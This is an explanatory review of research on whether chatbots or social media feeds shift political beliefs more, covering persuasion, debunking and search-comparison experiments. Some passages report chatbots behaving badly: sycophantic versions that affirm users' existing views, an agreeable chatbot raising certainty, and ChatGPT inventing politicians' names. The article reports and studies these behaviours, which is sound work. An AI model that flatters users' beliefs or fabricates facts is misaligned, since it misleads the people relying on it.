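A chatbot can have political effects without hardening anyone's beliefs. If it encourages people on both sides to act on the views they already hold, politics could become more heated while their belief ratings stay the same. A chatbot could also bring people's opinions closer together without changing what they do.

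Neither project measured votes or vaccinations. The petition researchers name vaccination as one of the higher-stakes behaviours that still need testing, and the donation researchers say the same of voting. Signing a petition takes a few minutes, and participants in the fundraising experiment could donate at most £1. A 20-point effect on signatures therefore doesn't imply a 20-point effect on votes.

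### Answering to please

As in the debunking experiments, some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A control group that chats about something else doesn't solve this, because its members get no hint of which answers the researchers want.

One solution is to ask again much later. In three experiments on attitudes, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had chatbots and people argue for positions on British policy, then surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The chatbots' average effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

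The researchers argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness. But only about a seventh of the effect lasted. The rest may have been genuine persuasion that wore off, or some of it may have been politeness from the start, and a follow-up can't be used to distinguish the two. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that some of the change was real, but much weaker evidence of how much.

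Another way to test whether people acted only to satisfy the researchers is to compare two persuaders with the same goal. In the donation experiment, people could tell they were supposed to give just as easily whether they talked to a canvasser or to Claude. If they had given only for that reason, the two groups should have donated similar amounts, but Claude's group gave about 15p more. The test is imperfect because people found Claude more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to, and may have felt more obliged to it.

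Researchers can also use measures that make it inconvenient to please them. Moving a slider from 60 to 70 takes no effort, whereas signing a petition means giving a campaign your name and email address. Some people might still sign as a favour after a pleasant chat, particularly since they can unsubscribe later. Gauthier and colleagues looked at which accounts people on X followed after seven weeks. Following accounts to please the researchers would have filled people's own feeds with unwanted posts.

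The Global Dialogues survey had none of these protections. Asking people about AI's psychological effects may have suggested to them that there were some to report, and the survey had no control group or later check. These weaknesses probably affect the comparison between chatbots and social media less than the individual figures, since people may have been just as eager to report effects from social media.

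## What do side-by-side tests show?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that randomly assigns people to a chatbot or a social media feed and measures beliefs in both groups. Searches of a large preprint archive and the wider web in late 2026 found none, though they could have missed unpublished work or a study in a medical database. The closest studies compare chatbots with search engines. In most of them, people learned about as much from either and ended up with similar opinions whichever they used.

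A fair direct test would be hard to design. Suppose researchers paid Ruth to scroll X and Tom to talk to a chatbot, each for 20 minutes a day for a month. Ruth would see whatever X showed her, while Tom would choose what to ask. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, about a third of the posts people saw were political, but Tom might ask only about recipes. The researchers could tell him to discuss politics, but then they would no longer be testing how people normally use a chatbot.

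### Chatbots and search engines

The UK AI Security Institute ran the largest of these comparisons, described in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. The researchers asked 1,147 people in the UK how much they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics showed how much people's answers changed without any research.

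Research made people agree more with true statements and less with false ones, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot users were slightly faster, averaging 18 minutes compared with 20.

The title slightly overstates the findings. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved accuracy by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. So the chatbots could have been about a third less effective than search, or about 50% more effective. The researchers had decided to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the interval extends beyond that in both directions, so the study doesn't show that the two methods were equally good.

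Researching these topics also moved people's political opinions on them in a progressive direction, again by similar amounts in both groups. The researchers found no difference in "extremism" either, but they counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale. If Ruth had gone from 60 to 95, they would have recorded no change, but they would have counted a move from 51 to 49.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, some used an ordinary version of GPT-4o, while others used a sycophantic version that supported whatever they already believed or a persuasive version that argued for a randomly chosen side. The version people used had no detectable effect on accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the sycophantic and persuasive versions did not change people's views more than the ordinary one. But opposite effects could have cancelled out. A chatbot that argues for a random side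 pushes people away from the truth about as often as towards it, so average accuracy would hardly change however persuasive it was. A sycophantic chatbot could similarly make people more certain of what they already believed, whether they were right or wrong.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two nationally representative experiments in which they randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no outside help, and asked them about crime rates or vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from Google users in learning or confidence.

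This fits the idea that people credit AI with making them surer partly because they use it to look things up.

These comparisons will become harder to repeat because, as the UK researchers point out, most search engines now show AI-generated summaries and the newest chatbots typically search the web.

### The "generative echo chamber"

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) gave an early warning that chatbots might be worse than search in *Generative Echo Chamber?*. They asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as universal healthcare, and then write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of documents.

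People asked the chatbots more one-sided questions than they asked the search engine. For example, a supporter of sanctuary cities might ask about the benefits of funding them but not the drawbacks. With the search engine, the share of queries that favoured people's existing views was 1.5 percentage points higher than the share that went against them, compared with 15 and 16 points for the two chatbots.

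Yet people's attitudes barely changed in any group, and their essays were equally one-sided. The groups differed when they read two new articles afterwards, one supporting their view and one opposing it. On a five-point scale, the search users agreed with the supporting article 0.80 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 1.79 and 1.89 points in the two chatbot groups. If that difference is real, using a chatbot made people less receptive to opposing arguments without making their positions more extreme. But each group had only about 40 people, who rated the articles only once, so some groups may have been more receptive to begin with.

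*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) has since shown that one-sided questions cause problems on search engines too. Across 21 studies with 9,906 participants, people tended to search in line with what they already believed, even when they weren't trying to confirm it. Some of the studies assigned participants opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and compared their beliefs afterwards.

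| Topic | Gap after opposite Google searches | Gap after opposite ChatGPT queries |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 SD | 0.53 SD |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 SD | 0.53 SD |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 SD | 0.50 SD |

Neither tool was consistently worse. The Google and ChatGPT results come from separate studies, so differences between the participants may explain some of the variation. ChatGPT's replies also acknowledged the opposing view, which could be why the gap on nuclear energy was much smaller.

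One-sided searches can also affect behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had googled the health benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had googled the risks.

Together, the two papers suggest that a chatbot could harden beliefs more than a search engine even if its answers are no more biased, because people ask it more biased questions. A chatbot can also correct for this by giving broader answers. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities, and secretly gave half of them answers that covered several perspectives. That half ended up with different beliefs from those who got narrower answers, and found the answers just as useful and relevant.

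### The "chat-chamber"

Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025), in *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, proposed that chatbots give people false information that fits their beliefs, and that people accept it without checking. They asked 114 people in India and Ireland to use either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google to find out which openly LGBTQIA+ politicians their country had elected.

Only three of the 25 people in India who asked ChatGPT about members of state legislatures got a correct answer, compared with 24 of the 25 who used Google. ChatGPT wrongly told 16 people that India had never elected the kind of legislator they asked about, and it gave the other six invented names. Many of the 23 participants interviewed said they had trusted ChatGPT's answers without checking them.

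This is good evidence of error but not of hardening, because the researchers did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after. It also isn't clear that the false answers suited people's beliefs. Over half of the interviewees called themselves liberal, and the most common false answer in India was that no such politician existed. One interviewee called the apparent visibility of LGBTQIA+ people in Indian politics a "surprising revelation", which sounds more like someone changing their mind than having a belief reinforced.

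The results also come from an old chatbot answering obscure questions. In the UK experiment, people using newer models became about as accurate as people using search, but the statements were about prominent issues. A chatbot may be reliable on a prominent issue, such as whether immigrants commit more crime, and still make up an obscure fact, such as the name of a village councillor.

### Conversations, texts and videos

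Feeds consist mostly of things other people have written or filmed, so comparing a chatbot with a fixed text comes a little closer to the missing experiment, a direct test of chatbots against feeds. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports that a chatbot reduced polarization about as much as a text did and as much as human partners paid to be persuasive. The chatbot was more enjoyable and did better on some measures of affective polarization.

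That seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a conversation persuaded people more than a short text did. The advantage of conversation may depend on how good the text is. In a feed, a persuasive text competes with hundreds of other posts, and none of these experiments reproduced that competition.

### Why the experiments don't line up

Without a direct test, we have to compare experiments on feeds with separate experiments on chatbots. These are the main results:

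| Experiment | Outcome | Duration | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | Eight political attitudes and beliefs | About three months | Unaltered feed | No detectable change, with effects of 0.12 SD or more ruled out |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm switched on | Views on policy and current events | About seven weeks | Chronological feed | 0.12 SD to the right |
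| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer or more hostile posts on X | Warmth towards the other party | Seven days | X's ordinary algorithmic feed | 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 colder |
| Costello and colleagues, first debunking experiment | Confidence in a conspiracy theory | 8.4 minutes | Unrelated chat | 16.8 points lower, as published in 2024, or about 20% |
| Rathje and colleagues, agreeable chatbot | Extremity and certainty on political issues | One short conversation | Chat about pets | 2.68 and 4.04 points higher |
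| Conlon and Schwardmann, default chatbot | Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | About three minutes | No chatbot | 0.22 SD smaller |
| Hewitt and colleagues, default chatbots | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | About ten minutes | The same people beforehand | 0.03 points larger on a 0–10 scale, not distinguishable from zero |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden arguments | Support for basic income | Eight weeks | The same chatbot without the arguments | 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side |
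| *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* | Belief in true and false statements | About 20 minutes | Search engine | No detectable difference |
| Sharma, Liao and Xiao, neutral chatbot | Attitudes on a controversial topic | One search session | Search engine | No detectable difference |

A chatbot produced the largest effect in the table, but that effect was on confidence in a conspiracy theory. Nobody has measured how seven weeks of an algorithmic feed affects such a belief, or how a debunking chatbot affects warmth towards the other party. The chatbot's larger effect may therefore be due more to the belief tested than to the medium.

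The amount of exposure also varies widely. Piccardi and colleagues' median participant had X open for 19 minutes a day, or more than two hours over the seven days of altered feeds. Dividing each effect by the time spent would not make the comparison fair, because people don't change their minds at a constant rate. Exposure can be unequal even within one experiment. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a test in which some people watched a 30-second video about the minimum wage, while others could discuss the topic with a chatbot for more than eight minutes. If the chatbot changed more minds, the extra time might explain why.

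A less obvious problem is that effects measured against different comparison groups can't be compared directly. Suppose an hour with a chatbot makes people's positions 2 points less extreme than no chatbot does, and an hour with an algorithmic feed makes them 1 point more extreme than a chronological feed does. The algorithmic feed could still moderate people more than the chatbot does, because we don't know what the chronological feed does. If the chronological feed makes positions 5 points less extreme than no feed does, the algorithmic feed makes them 4 points less extreme. To compare the two media, researchers would have to test both against the same alternative, such as an hour offline.

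Another difference is that the feed experiments adjusted a habit people already had, while the debunking experiments assigned people a conversation most would never have started. Feed use could still have had more influence overall, even though adjusting it had a small effect and the conversations had a large one.

### Converting the units

The effect sizes in the table are also on different scales. A 2-degree change on a feeling thermometer, a 0.12 SD change in policy views and a 20% fall in belief can't be ranked directly.

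To convert the thermometer result to standard deviations, we divide it by the SD of people's ratings. If ratings of the other party have an SD of 25 degrees, a 2-degree change is 0.08 SD. If the SD is 15 degrees, it is 0.13 SD. So the thermometer result could be slightly smaller or slightly larger than the 0.12 SD change in policy views.

A relative fall needs one more piece of information, which is where people started. A 20% fall is 16 points for someone who starts at 80 and 12 points for someone who starts at 60. Only then can we divide by the spread:

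| Reported effect | Size in points | If the SD is 15 points | If the SD is 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees on a thermometer | 2 | 0.13 SD | 0.08 SD |
| 0.12 SD | 1.8 or 3, depending on the SD | 0.12 SD | 0.12 SD |
| 20% fall from 80 | 16 | 1.07 SD | 0.64 SD |
| 20% fall from 60 | 12 | 0.80 SD | 0.48 SD |

Both spreads are illustrative assumptions, although 15 points is about the spread in the first debunking experiment, which excluded people who rated their theory below 50. The X experiments didn't exclude people by their views, so a fairer comparison would use the spread of belief in the whole population, which is probably wider. If that spread has an SD of 25 points, the 16-point fall is still more than five times the size of the change in policy views.

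The 0.12 SD can't really be converted back into points, because it comes from an index that combines many questions. Converting it into a share of people is also unreliable. If half of a group supports a policy and views follow a bell curve, a change of 0.36 SD should move about 14% of the group to the other side. When Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued openly against people's views, attitudes changed by 0.36 SD, but support for a specific payment changed by 21 percentage points. The share who switch depends on the question and on how many people were already close to changing their answer.

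Expressing all three effects in standard deviations shows how large each change was compared with how much people differ. But they are still changes in different things, and no formula can convert a change in warmth towards Republicans into an equivalent loss of confidence that the Moon landing was faked.

### From one exposure to a whole population

Most of the chatbot results in the table are based on one conversation per person. Velez and colleagues point out that experiments with persuasive chatbots measure how persuasive a chatbot is when a persuasive conversation takes place. The effect on a population also depends on how many people have such conversations, how often, and what they use the chatbot for.

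Far more people get political information from social media than from chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered American voters. In it, 53% said they were likely to use social media to learn about candidates, compared with 15% for chatbots. If feeds made each of those social media users 1 point more extreme, the average across all voters would rise by 0.53 points. Chatbots would have to make each of their users about 3.5 points more extreme to have the same effect.

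The gap was similar in the UK around the 2024 election, when a UK AI Security Institute survey found that 36% of people got political information from social media and 9% from chatbots. But the chatbot figure depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked about specific uses of chatbots instead, they estimated from the answers that 13% of eligible voters had used one to look up politics or current affairs.

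The same arithmetic applies to loosening beliefs. Suppose 1,000 people are each 80% confident that the Moon landings were fake. If a debunking dialogue lowers one person's confidence to 64%, the group's average falls by 0.016 percentage points. A widely shared post that lowers everyone's confidence by 0.1 points would reduce the average about six times as much, although nobody would notice the change in any one person.

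AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. An advertisement could still have a larger total effect if it reached more than four times as many people, and advertisements reach people who weren't looking for them.

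How people use each medium matters as much as how many use it. Ruth might talk to a chatbot for an hour a day about recipes and spreadsheets, then see 50 political posts in ten minutes on X. The feed has many more chances to change her political beliefs. The chatbot has more chances to influence someone who asks it every night whether the neighbours are spying on them, but a survey would count that person as just one user.
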